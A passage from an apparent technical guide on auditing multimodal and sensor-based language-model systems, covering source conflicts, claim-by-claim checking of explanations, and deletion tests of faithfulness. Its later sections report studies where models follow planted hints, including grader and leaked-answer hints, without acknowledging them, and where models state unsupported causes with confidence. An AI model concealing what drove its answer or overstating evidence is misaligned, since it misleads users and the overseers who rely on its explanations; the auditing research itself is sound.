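The two studies appear to contradict each other. Carletti and colleagues found that Qwen3 models favoured numbers over text, while Zhang and colleagues found that models ignored numbers almost completely. Differences between the models are probably not the main reason, because both studies include a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

The difference more likely comes from what it takes to interpret the numbers. A risk score of 0.96 only has to be compared with the 0.5 in the question. Interpreting an acceleration of 0.2801 requires knowing how that feature behaves when people walk or sit, which the prompt doesn't explain. The competing text also differed. The written summaries described a trend from which the model still had to predict the next value, while the users' claims came close to naming one of the answer options.

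Other studies also suggest that models have no fixed preference for a format. In *Which Source Wins?*, Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026) gave models an image and a text that supported different answers, then made one progressively harder to read. When the image was a picture of an arithmetic problem, five of six open models reacted more strongly to damaged text than to a damaged image. When the image was a chart and the text was a report, all six reacted more strongly to the damaged chart. GPT-5.6-Luna, a newer model, showed the same reversal. When the chart was lightly blurred, it still followed the chart in 96.5% of the answers that matched either source, and it moved towards the report only when the blur was worse.

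Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, removed the difference in content by presenting passages either as ordinary text or as pictures of text. They gave 13 models one of each, with conflicting answers, and scored the preference as:

preference = 100 × (image followed − text followed) ÷ (image followed + text followed)

Reversing the order of the image and text changed the preferred format in eight models on one dataset and in six on the other. On the first dataset, GPT-5.4 scored +1.8 when the image came first and +63.4 when the text came first. On the second, its scores were +4.4 and +6.9. A builder who tested GPT-5.4 only on the second dataset would have concluded that order hardly mattered.

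With late fusion, the model can read the label "running" as easily as a user's claim. But a score such as 0.13 may be harder to interpret, like Zhang and colleagues' motion features, because the prompt doesn't indicate what counts as a high score for that label. If so, the model could read the label and largely ignore the score, as Gemini may have done with "Animal" in the workout clip.

### Speech against a transcript

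In *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen*, Billa (2026) tested whether models follow the audio or the transcript when the two disagree. Each of the 57,602 cases paired a speech recording with a transcript with one wrong detail, such as "five cats" instead of "three cats". The prompt included a warning that the transcript might be wrong and an instruction to answer from the audio.

| Model | Accuracy with audio alone | Followed the wrong transcript |
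|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 97.2% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 23.2% |
| Ultravox | 82.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 77.9% | 63.2% |

These results are much easier to interpret than those for the motion sensor because Billa also tested the audio alone. Gemini could understand almost every recording but still followed the wrong transcript in about one in six cases.

In another control, Billa replaced the recording with an automatic transcript, so the model had to choose between two texts. Gemini then followed the wrong text in only 1.6% of cases and GPT-4o in 0.9%. The comparison leaves out the effect of transcription errors, because Billa used only cases where the automatic transcript had the key detail right. These models were far more likely to follow a source once it was converted to text. This supports late fusion when the converter is accurate, but a wrong label can also influence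 the model as much as a right one.

The wording of the prompt strongly affected how often Gemini followed the wrong transcript. In English and Japanese, it did so in 19.0% of cases with the standard warning. The rate fell to 7.9% when the prompt told Gemini to ignore the transcript completely, and to 3.8% when the prompt described the transcript as deliberately corrupted. Telling Gemini to write down the speech before answering raised the rate to 33.0%, possibly because this gave it another chance to copy the transcript.

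So reliability warnings can work, even though Carletti and colleagues found them to be a weak cue. But this was an easy case, because the warning was blunt and the source was always wrong. The experiment did not measure how often the same warning would make Gemini reject a correct transcript. The instruction to count each source once did similar harm by causing good evidence to be discarded.

Further training had a more obvious drawback. Billa trained the language-model part of Ultravox on examples where the audio and transcript disagreed, which reduced how often it followed the wrong transcript from 49.4% to 25.5%. But its accuracy with audio alone fell from 80.1% to 56.3%, a drop that testing only on conflicts would have missed.

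These four models are old. Nobody appears to have run the same test on the newest audio models, so the percentages may not apply to them.

### Conflicting signs in intensive care

Researchers decide which source is right when they create a conflict artificially, but real sources can disagree without either being wrong. In *CARE*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 intensive-care cases in which the patient had no recorded pain and was not agitated, but had spent more than five minutes of the past hour with low blood pressure. A model had to use 22 features to predict whether the patient's organ function would clearly worsen in the next 12 hours, which happened in exactly half of the cases.

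The calm appearance and the blood pressure disagree in the same way in every case, so a model can't succeed by always following one of them. The researchers used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of worsening patients and the share of stable patients that a method correctly identifies, so guessing scores 50%.

| Method | Worsening patients identified | Stable patients identified | Balanced accuracy |
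|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS, one prompt | 19.8% | 83.4% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3.5, one prompt | 38.0% | 60.0% | 49.0% |
| LLaDA2.1, one prompt | 93.9% | 6.9% | 50.4% |
| Vote among the three models | 42.9% | 56.0% | 49.4% |
| CARE with GPT-OSS | 52.2% | 57.0% | 54.6% |
| Random forest, trained on labelled cases | 54.6% | 66.8% | 60.7% |

GPT-OSS and LLaDA both scored close to chance, so they may have had different default answers. The results don't show that GPT-OSS relied on the patients' appearance or that LLaDA relied on their blood pressure. Combining the models did not help, as two methods in which they debated before answering scored 50.9% and 49.9%.

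CARE, the researchers' own method, splits the decision into stages. GPT-5 writes a scale of five risk levels without seeing any patient data. Ordinary software places the patient on the scale, and a local model requests more measurements. GPT-5 then suggests how the risk level might change, still without seeing the patient's values, and the local model decides. CARE improved balanced accuracy by 3 percentage points with GPT-OSS and made its answers much less one-sided. With LLaDA, balanced accuracy fell slightly to 49.5%. A shorter version, in which GPT-OSS only requested measurements and decided, reached 54.1%, so the other stages added little.

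The random forest, a conventional statistical method that learns from examples, reached only 60.7% even with training, so these 22 features probably contain little information about which patients will get worse. Most of the language models' errors may therefore come from weak evidence, and only some from a failure to resolve the conflict. A builder with labelled data should train a simple classifier on the same inputs before attributing errors to the language model.

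### A test matrix for a new system

A builder can run these tests on a system with two sources, such as sound labels and motion labels, and can easily create conflicts from labelled clips. Replacing the motion rows of a dishwashing clip with those from a running clip leaves only the sound labels correct, and replacing the sound rows instead does the reverse. The number of rows should stay the same, because repeated reports from one source can increase that source's influence on the model.

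| Test | What the model receives | Prompts per clip | What to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Default | The question and options only | 1 | Any answer that the model gives unusually often |
| 2. Each source alone | One source at a time | 2 | Accuracy well above test 1 |
| 3. Agreement | Both original sources | 1 | Accuracy at least as high as the better source alone |
| 4. Conflict | Each source right in turn, in both orders | 4 | Whether the model follows the same source in both orders |
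| 5. Options | Test 4 with the answer options rearranged | 4 | Little change from test 4 |
| 6. Format | Test 4 with the same content in another layout, such as sentences instead of rows | 4 | Little change from test 4 |
| 7. Reliability | Test 4 with each source's measured accuracy in the prompt | 4 | A shift towards the more accurate source |

With 100 clips, this takes 2,000 prompts, and each percentage has a margin of error of up to about 10 points. Answers that match neither source need their own count, because they made up most of Llama's and GLM-4's answers on the health conflicts.

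The result of Test 2 determines how to interpret the other tests. If accuracy with one source alone is near the default level, the builder should first change that source's format or train a simple classifier on it to see whether it contains useful information. If the model can use both sources but its choice changes with their order, the builder can run each case in both orders and treat the answer as uncertain if it changes.

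For test 7, the builder must decide which source should take priority for each question. A heart-rate sensor is usually more reliable about an irregular heartbeat, while the wearer is more reliable about pain. If a user's claim is one of the inputs, the builder should apply the same tests to it as to a sensor. The builder should also apply them to any second model that acts as a judge, because judges can favour a familiar kind of sensor. After any change meant to correct a preference, the builder should repeat tests 2 and 3 to check that the model can still use each source when the sources don't conflict.

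## Checking each claim against the record

Constructed conflicts measure how a system behaves over hundreds of clips, but an auditor often has to judge one explanation against one record of classifier outputs. It is safer to check each claim separately than to judge the explanation as a whole, because a few accurate details make the rest seem trustworthy.

### A procedure for one explanation

1. Split the explanation into claims that could each be true or false on their own. "The tap ran, then a glass broke" contains two events and an order, so it makes three claims.
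2. Mark each claim as an observation, an inference or a cause. An observation restates a classifier output ("the top label at step 4 is 'Glass'"). An inference goes from outputs to an event ("a glass broke"). A cause is a reason for the event ("because the wearer was tired").
3. Find the time steps behind each claim. If the explanation cites none, search the record for some and note that the citation is the auditor's own.
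4. Compare the label, score and timing with the record. Words such as "strong" and "throughout" are claims about scores and timing, so Gemini's "strongly indicates" in the workout clip would fail here.
5. Read the rest of the record for outputs that count against the explanation and do not appear in it.
6. For each inference and cause, accept the observations and ask whether the claim follows. The likelihood ratio shows how strongly the outputs support it.

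Many sentences that look like observations are inferences. "The tap ran", for example, is inferred in one step from the label "Water tap", so it is only as reliable as the classifier that produced the label. The auditor should check the label first, then the event.

### A broken glass

In this invented record, someone is at a kitchen sink for twelve seconds.

| Time step | Top sound labels and scores | Motion label |
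|---|---|---|
| 1 (0–2 s) | Water tap 0.41, Liquid 0.15 | standing |
| 2 (2–4 s) | Water tap 0.36, Dishes 0.22 | standing |
| 3 (4–6 s) | Dishes 0.33, Water tap 0.20 | standing |
| 4 (6–8 s) | Glass 0.44, Dishes 0.27 | bending over |
| 5 (8–10 s) | Dishes 0.25, Speech 0.10 | bending over |
| 6 (10–12 s) | Dishes 0.31, Glass 0.18 | standing |

A language model writes: "The tap runs at steps 1 and 2, and dishes clatter at step 3. At step 4 the top sound is 'Glass' (0.44), and the wearer bends over at steps 4 and 5. They dropped a glass while washing up and bent down to collect the pieces, probably because they were tired."

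| Claim | Kind | What the record contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Water tap" leads at steps 1 and 2 | Observation | 0.41 and 0.36 | Accurate |
| "Dishes" leads at step 3 | Observation | 0.33 | Accurate |
| "Glass" leads at step 4 with 0.44 | Observation | 0.44 | Accurate |
| The motion label is "bending over" at steps 4 and 5 | Observation | That label at both steps | Accurate |
| The wearer was washing up | Inference | Tap or dish sounds at every step | Supported |
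| A glass fell and broke | Inference | A label that also fits a clink | Unsupported |
| The wearer collected the pieces | Inference | A label that also fits loading a dishwasher | Unsupported |
| Tiredness caused the accident | Cause | No measure of tiredness | Unsupported |

Every label, score and time step in the explanation is accurate, so it would pass a check of its citations alone. But it leaves out step 6, where "Glass" appears again while the dish sounds continue. Two clinks a few seconds apart fit someone stacking glasses at least as well as someone clearing up a broken one.

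The inference is weak because a breakage can be unlikely even when both cited readings favour it. Suppose "Glass" leads at some point in 60% of dishwashing clips with a breakage and 5% of those without, a ratio of 12 to 1. Suppose also that bending over independently favours a breakage 3 to 1, so that the two readings together favour it 36 to 1. If a glass breaks in only one dishwashing clip in 500, the odds of a breakage after both readings are 36 to 499, a probability of about 7%.

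Five of the eight claims pass (63%), but that figure is misleading because readers will mostly remember the unsupported claim that a glass broke. Reporting each kind of claim separately is more useful. All four observations pass, but only one of the three inferences and none of the causes do. A glass may still have broken, so the auditor should use "contradicted" only when the record contains evidence against a claim.

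### Explanations of unusual days

Zhu and colleagues ran a similar check on 14,922 explanations in the study where they defined epistemic overreach. They used phone and wearable data from three groups of US college students and looked for days when a student's activity, sleep or mood fell at least one standard deviation below that student's recent average. Each model received three days of data, ending with the unusual day, and had to explain what may have contributed to the drop.

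One standard deviation is a low threshold. If the daily values followed a normal distribution, about one day in six would meet it, and many of those days would have no particular cause. Asking for an explanation already suggests that there is one.

The researchers varied the amount of evidence. The smallest version contained activity, sleep and mood. The middle version added signals such as conversation, calls and phone use. The largest also included context, which was classes and deadlines in one dataset, and location and the university calendar in the other two. Three small models, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-7B and GPT-5-nano, wrote the explanations.

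There were also two prompts. The open prompt included mild reminders to separate observations from interpretations and flag weak evidence, so it was already more careful than a typical user's question. The bounded prompt also required the model to use only the listed evidence, propose no cause it could not trace to the data, treat missing values as missing, and hedge when the evidence was thin.

A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then answered 16 yes-or-no questions about each explanation. The score is the share of "yes" answers, so 0 means no overreach and each form of overreach adds 0.0625.

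| Type of overreach | Questions | Example | Average with the open prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | 3 | Naming a cause that the evidence does not support | 0.295–0.394 |
| Confidence | 3 | Presenting speculation as established | 0.232–0.263 |
| Diagnosis | 3 | Inferring a state of mind that nothing measured | 0.167–0.220 |
| Missing context | 3 | Treating missing data as a sign that nothing happened | 0.017–0.035 |
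| Timing | 4 | Putting events in the wrong order | Close to 0 |

Unsupported causes made up the largest share of errors in all three datasets, and they usually followed a correct description of the day. Timing errors were rare, but with only three daily records, there were few chances to get the order wrong.

| Dataset | Students | Unusual days | Open prompt | Bounded prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
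| StudentLife | 45 | 229 | 0.168 | 0.098 |
| GLOBEM | 237 | 300 | 0.139 | 0.083 |
| CollegeExperience | 150 | 300 | 0.142 | 0.090 |

Explanations averaged between two and three forms of overreach with the open prompt and about one and a half with the bounded prompt. These scores are not error rates, because a single sentence blaming stress can count as an unsupported cause, a speculative mechanism and overstated certainty, while an explanation with five invented causes may score no higher than an explanation with one.

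The bounded prompt's benefit depended heavily on the model. It cut GPT-5-nano's score by about 60% in every dataset, but Qwen's by only 6% to 18%.

### More evidence, and one model's very low scores

More evidence did not reliably reduce overreach. The table gives the open-prompt scores, with the least evidence first in each cell.

| Model | StudentLife | GLOBEM | CollegeExperience |
|---|---|---|---|
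| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.123, 0.117, 0.123 | 0.123, 0.023, 0.016 | 0.131, 0.123, 0.016 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.175, 0.175, 0.159 | 0.177, 0.143, 0.144 | 0.169, 0.151, 0.090 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.211, 0.208, 0.223 | 0.193, 0.213, 0.215 | 0.194, 0.207, 0.200 |

On all three datasets, GPT-5-nano scored slightly worse with the most evidence than with the least. The average GLOBEM score across the three models fell from 0.164 to 0.125, but nearly all of that drop came from Llama. Without Llama, the average fell from 0.185 to 0.180.

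Llama's drop to 0.016 means about one marked question in every four explanations. Zhu and colleagues describe Llama as more conservative and closer to the observed record. That is possible, and in one of their printed examples Llama lists a day's values without naming a cause. But that example comes from the version with the least evidence, where Llama's average was not especially low.

Short or failed outputs could produce the same scores. Every question in the rubric is about a possible fault, so an empty or garbled explanation would score a perfect 0. The total of 14,922 equals the number of days multiplied by the number of combinations of model, prompt and evidence, which suggests that the researchers did not exclude unusable outputs. They do not report output lengths or how many outputs failed.

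Restraint also seems a poor explanation for the pattern. The drop is sudden, it comes at different amounts of evidence in GLOBEM and CollegeExperience, and it never happens in StudentLife. Where Llama's scores were lowest, the bounded prompt raised them slightly, for example from 0.016 to 0.026. A 3-billion-parameter model may have struggled with a long block of sensor data, but the published figures aren't enough to tell. Someone with the outputs could count the words in each one, check how many outputs discuss the unusual day, and rescore only those.

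Llama's results also affect the comparison between datasets. StudentLife had the highest open-prompt average, and the researchers suggest that its classes and deadlines gave the models more material for stories. With the least evidence, which included no classes or deadlines, the three datasets scored almost the same (0.170, 0.164 and 0.165). But their scores diverged with more evidence mainly because Llama's score fell sharply in two of them.

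The bounded prompt still helps when Llama is excluded, reducing the average score across the other two models by between 38% and 43%.

### Why "may suggest stress" can still overreach

The bounded prompt told models to use phrases such as "may suggest" when evidence was weak. Zhu and colleagues point out that a model can follow that instruction and still go beyond the data. In one of their examples, a student had slept almost 14 hours and barely moved. Llama wrote that the reason for the low activity could not be determined conclusively, but still offered possible reasons. The judge marked five forms of overreach.

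"Low activity may suggest stress" is a weaker claim than "stress caused the low activity", but it still implies that low activity is more likely when the student is stressed than when they are relaxed (a likelihood ratio above 1). If this student is just as inactive on relaxed days, the ratio is 1 and the claim is wrong, even though it is hedged.

An auditor can test a claim such as "low activity may suggest stress" by replacing the cause. "Low activity may suggest a good book" and "low activity may suggest rain" fit the same record equally well. If nothing in the data supports stress over these alternatives, the model produced that explanation for some other reason, probably because stress is a common topic in writing about students. A supported version would be "Activity was well below this student's usual level, and nothing in the record explains why."

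The record itself can be wrong. One GLOBEM day has 25.67 hours of sleep, and the researchers' software flagged it as a day of poor sleep because it was below that student's average. A day has 24 hours, so something had probably gone wrong in the processing. GPT-5-nano described the value as unusual and suggested possible causes. The judge objected to those causes, but the rubric has no question about impossible inputs, and "25.67 hours" would pass a check against the record. An auditor should run simple range checks on the readings before checking any claims.

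### How far to trust the scores

Two of the study's authors independently reviewed 100 explanations. They agreed on whether an explanation contained any overreach in 75% of cases, and on 86.3% of the individual questions. Much of the agreement on individual questions could arise by chance, because most answers are "no". If each reviewer had answered "yes" at random to about 12% of questions, roughly the judge's rate, they would have agreed on 79%.

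Their scores for the same explanation differed by 0.091 on average, which is more than the average effect of the bounded prompt (0.052 to 0.070). Random disagreement like this mostly cancels out over thousands of explanations, so the averages are much more reliable than any single score. The rubric is therefore less suited to approving or rejecting individual explanations.

A consistent bias in the judge would not cancel out. The review compared the two authors' judgments, and the paper doesn't report how often the judge agreed with either of them. The judge's input also included a column naming the prompt behind each explanation. The judge might have been more lenient when that column showed that the model had received strict rules, which would exaggerate the benefit of those rules. Hiding the column would easily prevent this.

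Nobody appears to have repeated the study with larger models. Its scores do not predict how often a current frontier model would claim more than the data supports, but they show that a correct description of the data is weak evidence that the stated cause is supported.

### Claim checks on hearts and machines

Later studies have split explanations into claims about signals that are easier to verify than a student's week. *Do Time-Series QA Systems Read the Time Series?* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) checks two systems that answer questions about numerical series. Its 2,600 questions cover industrial equipment, energy, healthcare and several other fields. The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, received the series but not the correct answers.

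| Check | TimeOmni-1 | TimeOmni-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Single claims that the data support | 49.4% | 50.1% |
| Explanations that pass a strict test of all their facts | 2.1% | 11.2% |
| Explanations whose key inferences are all valid | 27.3% | 34.3% |
| Explanations whose conclusion matches the system's own answer | 64.0% | 92.2% |

The gap between the top two rows is partly due to arithmetic. If an explanation made five independent claims, each with a 50% chance of being right, all five would be right only about 3% of the time.

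Errors in fact and errors in inference also occurred separately. When asked which of two series had the larger range, TimeOmni-1 correctly calculated ranges of 14 and about 7.29, then chose the second series. In another case, it gave the correct peak value, 3.2724, but placed it at position 72 instead of 100. Timing errors may have been rare in the student study only because a three-day period gives few opportunities for them.

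The judge's labels for these explanations are well tested. A person who could not see the labels agreed with 95.8% of 240 claim labels and 89% of 100 verdicts on inference. However, both systems are small, and the published percentages combine results for machines with those for every other field, so they do not show how often explanations of machine faults fail.

*How Well Do Multimodal Models Reason on ECG Signals?* (Xu, Haresamudram and colleagues, 2026) uses code instead of the judge's reading to check explanations of electrocardiograms (ECGs), which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Claude Opus 4.5 splits an explanation into findings, such as "the intervals between beats are irregular", then writes and runs a program that measures each one in the ECG.

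The researchers tested this checker on cardiologists' notes, which should mostly be right, and on copies in which they had reversed terms, such as changing "wide" to "narrow". It confirmed 83% of the findings in the real notes. It passed every finding in 67% of the real notes and 12% of the reversed ones. A full pass is therefore about 5.4 times as common for a real note, which makes it useful evidence that a note is right, but far from proof.

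Doctors on the team examined a set of real notes that had failed and traced 63% of the failures to the tool that marks where each wave begins and ends. Some were near misses, such as a measurement of 121 milliseconds against a limit of 120. In 17% of the failures, the cardiologist's note was wrong and the code was right.

Language models did much worse than the cardiologists. Only about 15% to 16% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's explanations had every finding confirmed. Length may account for some of this difference, since a longer explanation has more chances to fail. When only half of the findings had to be confirmed, 94% of the cardiologists' notes passed, compared with 70% to 80% of the models' explanations. The models' diagnostic accuracy was only weakly related to whether their findings were real (correlation 0.18). For instance, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly diagnosed a heart attack but cited deep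 waves that were not in the recording.

*ECG-Reasoning-Benchmark* (Oh, Chung and colleagues, 2026) shows more precisely where models fail by asking them one question at a time. For each finding behind a diagnosis, a model had to choose the right criterion, decide whether the finding was present, show where it was, and decide whether the evidence was now sufficient. Most models chose the right criterion but then failed to find it in the recording. The best model answered the whole sequence correctly in about 7% of cases, or 11% with more lenient scoring.

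A model that was right 80% of the time on each of twelve questions in a chain would complete only 7% of the chains. When the researchers gave one medical model the correct findings, its accuracy on the diagnosis rose from 57% to 99%. The model could reason from the findings but could not find them itself, so anyone checking its explanations should spend most of the time on the observations. In the student study, the models described the data well, so the causes they proposed needed more checking.

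### Using a language model as the judge

Checking by hand is slow, so most large audits will use a language model for at least part of the work. Splitting text into claims seems to be the easy part. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors examined 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. They found that one claim misstated the answer and that the model had missed three others. Those answers were about people, science and places, and sensor explanations may be harder to split.

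Judging the claims is less dependable. *TSQueryBench* (Sivalingam, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) gave six models artificial series with explanations that were correct, partly correct or wrong. The partly correct ones had numbers that were off by up to 15%. When judging one explanation at a time, the models chose the right label between 29% and 72% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The paper concludes that models judge explanations "reliably", which is too generous for most of these six. The test was slightly unfair, because some of the altered numbers had barely changed. Most of the models were small or old, and GPT-5.6 Sol's agreement with a human suggests that newer ones do much better.

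Comparing a number with a record does not require a language model. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) uses ordinary software to check numerical claims and a language model only for interpretive ones. The paper deals with explanations of how language models work internally, but the same division suits classifier outputs. A short program can look up "Glass, 0.44, step 4" in the record, and a person or a model can then judge whether a glass broke.

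For interpretive claims, the verdict depends on the judge's instructions. Zhu and colleagues told their judge to be strict and not to rescue an explanation with common sense. *LLaTiSA* (2026), which covers time-series questions, instructs its checker to "accept plausible narratives" if they match the trend. *SciLens* (2026), a checker for scientific claims, treats mechanisms as background that needs no proof unless the evidence contradicts them. "The student moved less because of stress" would fail under the strict instructions but could pass under the other two. Readers therefore need the judge's prompt to interpret a support score.

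A judge also needs to see the sensor readings. Oh and colleagues criticise evaluations in which the judge compares an explanation with a model-written reference without seeing the heart recording. Such a judge can recognise a textbook description of a disease but cannot tell whether it matches this patient's recording. Rewarding explanations for citing findings has a similar weakness. One scale in *ECG-R1* (2026) gives 80 out of 100 to an explanation that explicitly cites heart findings and links them to diagnoses, and the broken-glass explanation would do well on an equivalent scale.

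An auditor can test a judge before relying on it by planting errors, much as Xu and colleagues did with the reversed notes. The auditor takes explanations that a person has already checked and changes a label in some, moves an event to another time step in others, deletes a contrary reading, or adds a cause that no stream measured. The auditor should count each kind of error separately, because a judge that catches every wrong number may still accept every invented cause. With 100 planted errors of one kind, a catch rate of 90% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. The judge should also be given the unaltered explanations, because a judge that rejects everything would catch every planted error.

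## Testing whether the stated reasons drove the answer

A claim check can confirm that "Glass" was the top label at step 4 of the kitchen record, but testing whether that label affected the answer requires changing the readings and running the system again. An explanation does well in these tests if the readings it cites affect the answer and the readings it leaves out do not.

These tests compare the explanation with the model's behaviour without examining its internals. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026), models predict their own answers when an image or a text is removed or supplied. The paper calls this kind of match "behavioral faithfulness" and makes no claim about internal computation. Such a match is enough for most audits, which mainly need to establish which readings could have changed the answer.

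### Seven runs of each clip

The auditor makes seven runs of each clip, with the same settings as the live system:

1. Run the original readings and keep the answer and the explanation.
2. Run the same readings again. Any change in the answer is chance variation.
3. Delete one stream that the explanation cites.
4. Delete one stream that it does not cite.
5. Replace the label that the explanation relies on most with one that supports a different answer, and keep the score.
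6. Put the time steps in a random order, if the explanation relies on their order.
7. Replace all the readings with placebo input, which is classifier outputs with no information about the true event.

A second language model then tries to predict the answers from runs 3 to 6 using the original answer and explanation. With 200 clips, the system needs at most 1,400 runs.

Someone should mark the cited streams after run 1 and before the other runs, so their results cannot influence the marks. If an explanation cites several streams, the auditor should pick one at random. The uncited inputs should also include parts of the prompt that are not readings, such as the worked example, the order of the options and any earlier answer the system passes back to the model.

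Different ways of removing information from a stream have different side effects. Chen and colleagues define six edits for numerical series. The right-hand column lists suggested equivalents for classifier labels.

| Edit | Effect on a numerical series | Equivalent for labels |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle | Keeps the values but randomises their order | The same rows in random order |
| Flat | Replaces every value with the mean | The stream's most common label at every step |
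| Noise | Draws random values with the same mean and spread | Labels drawn at their usual frequencies |
| Swap | Uses the series from another, similar record | Rows from another clip |
| Zero | Sets every value to 0 | None, because a score of 0 is itself a reading |
| Answer-only | Removes the series and marks it as omitted | "Not available" at every step |

Deleting a sensor stream can add information, because a gap can be evidence. Replacing the stream with rows from another clip leaves no gap but adds evidence for another event. If the answer changes under both edits, the stream probably influenced the original answer.

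Replacing a label tests a more specific claim. If the model answered "a glass broke" because of "Glass 0.44", changing that row to "Speech 0.44" should change the answer. If the model gives the same answer and now cites "Speech" as support, for example by saying that someone exclaimed over the broken glass, it is probably fitting the readings to an answer it would have given anyway.

The shuffle should move all the streams together, so that labels from the same two seconds stay side by side. Short clips need several shuffles, because a random order of three time steps matches the original one time in six.

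A good source of placebo input is an empty room with the watch lying on a table, because the classifiers will still return labels. A complete set of readings from a vacuuming clip doesn't work as a placebo, since a good model should confidently answer "vacuuming". Suppose the model writes a confident explanation for 170 of 200 real clips (85%) and 150 of 200 placebo clips (75%). Confident wording is then only 1.13 times as common for real clips as for placebo clips, so it is almost no help in judging the strength of the evidence.

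### Counting causes that did nothing

Two rates summarise the deletion runs. One is the share of cited inputs that have no effect on the answer, and the other is the share of uncited inputs that do have an effect. Both need a correction for chance variation:

cited inputs with no effect = 100% − (changes after deleting a cited stream − changes on an unchanged rerun)

uncited inputs with an effect = changes after deleting an uncited stream − changes on an unchanged rerun

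These are invented results for 200 clips:

| Run | Answers that changed | Rate | Rate minus chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged rerun | 16 | 8% | – |
| Cited stream deleted | 60 | 30% | 22% |
| Uncited stream deleted | 30 | 15% | 7% |

So 78% of the cited streams had no effect on the answer, while 7% of the uncited streams affected it. Without subtracting the rate at which answers change by chance, the second figure would be 15%. The subtraction slightly understates the effects, by at most two percentage points here, because some answers that changed by chance would have changed after the deletion anyway.

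If the clips are independent, the 95% intervals are about 71% to 85% for the cited streams and 1% to 13% for the uncited ones. Two hundred clips are enough to show that most citations had no effect, but too few to measure hidden influences precisely.

The rates describe the system as a whole, so they can't show whether the stated reasons drove the answer in a particular case. To check one explanation, the auditor can run each version of the clip 20 times. If the model answers "washing dishes" in 19 of 20 runs with the original clip and 8 of 20 without the sound labels, the labels clearly mattered. Repeated runs also reveal deletions that make an answer less likely without overturning it. If deleting a stream lowers the probability of an answer from 95% to 70%, the stream has a real effect, but a single run without it would usually still give the same answer.

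### When either of two cues would do

Redundancy can also produce a high rate of citations with no effect. Suppose the sound labels and the captions both indicate dishes. If the auditor deletes either one, the other still leads the model to answer "washing dishes". Each test alone suggests that the deleted stream was irrelevant, even though the model relied on the pair.

Here are invented results for a second system, again with 200 clips:

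| Streams deleted | Answers that changed | Original answer kept |
|---|---|---|
| None (unchanged rerun) | 16 | 92% |
| Sound labels | 20 | 90% |
| Captions | 24 | 88% |
| Both | 110 | 45% |

After subtracting the changes expected by chance, deleting the labels changes 2% of answers and deleting the captions changes 4%, but deleting both changes 47%. An auditor who deleted only one stream at a time would mistakenly conclude that the explanations cited the wrong evidence.

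The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides the joint effect between the two streams by averaging what each adds with and without the other. The labels add 2 points with the captions (92 − 90) and 43 without them (88 − 45), an average of 22.5. The captions add 4 and 45, an average of 24.5. The two averages add up to the joint effect of 47 points.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes the same weakness in methods that score one word at a time, which miss words that matter only in combination. With four streams, the auditor can test all 16 combinations, which takes 3,200 runs for 200 clips. Individual labels have too many combinations to test them all, so it makes sense to group them by the event or microphone they came from.

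Redundancy can exist inside the model too. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which a model still gave 12 as the square root of 144 after researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from its written reasoning. The model may have memorized the answer, calculated it, or done both. Deleting a written step, like deleting a stream, can therefore leave the answer unchanged even if the model had used what was deleted.

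### Hints that models follow without mentioning them

Most of the evidence on faithfulness comes from exam questions with an added hint. If a model switches to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint in its reasoning, an input it didn't cite changed its answer.

The method dates from 2023, when, according to Barez and colleagues, Turpin and colleagues arranged multiple-choice options so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern but never mentioned it in their explanations. Their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. In the same year, Lanham and colleagues cut short or altered the written reasoning of Claude models and found that its influence on the answer varied greatly between tasks. Those models are now obsolete. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues reported that when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged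 the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, applied the method to 12 open reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint, then again with each of six kinds of hint that favoured a wrong option. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the hinted answer after one of the five kinds of hint added as text. Young then used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint as a reason for the answer. The acknowledgement rate was 69.7% overall, and ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained very little of the difference.

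| Hint | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% |
| A professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained the answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

The top row matters most for live sensor systems, because many of them include the model's previous answer in the next prompt. If models behave the same way in these systems, a model could repeat "washing dishes" because it gave that answer a minute ago, then cite the latest sounds as the reason. Deleting the previous answer from the prompt would test this.

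Young ran each question only once without a hint, so some of the switches may be chance variation. Counting only switches to one particular wrong option limits this problem, but repeating the original question would have measured it.

In a separate keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning traces mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final replies. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its traces and none of its replies. The prompt asked the model to select one answer, and a brief reply may omit most of the reasoning for ordinary reasons, so Young's suggestion that models suppress the acknowledgement may be too strong. But users of a sensor system usually see only the reply, so an auditor should test that text even if the hidden reasoning discloses more.

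### One set of outputs, three rates

The 69.7% depends on how the judge defines an acknowledgement. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways. A keyword search found acknowledgements in 74.4% of them. Having a panel of three language models judge the cases with no keyword match raised the figure to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4 alone gave 69.7%.

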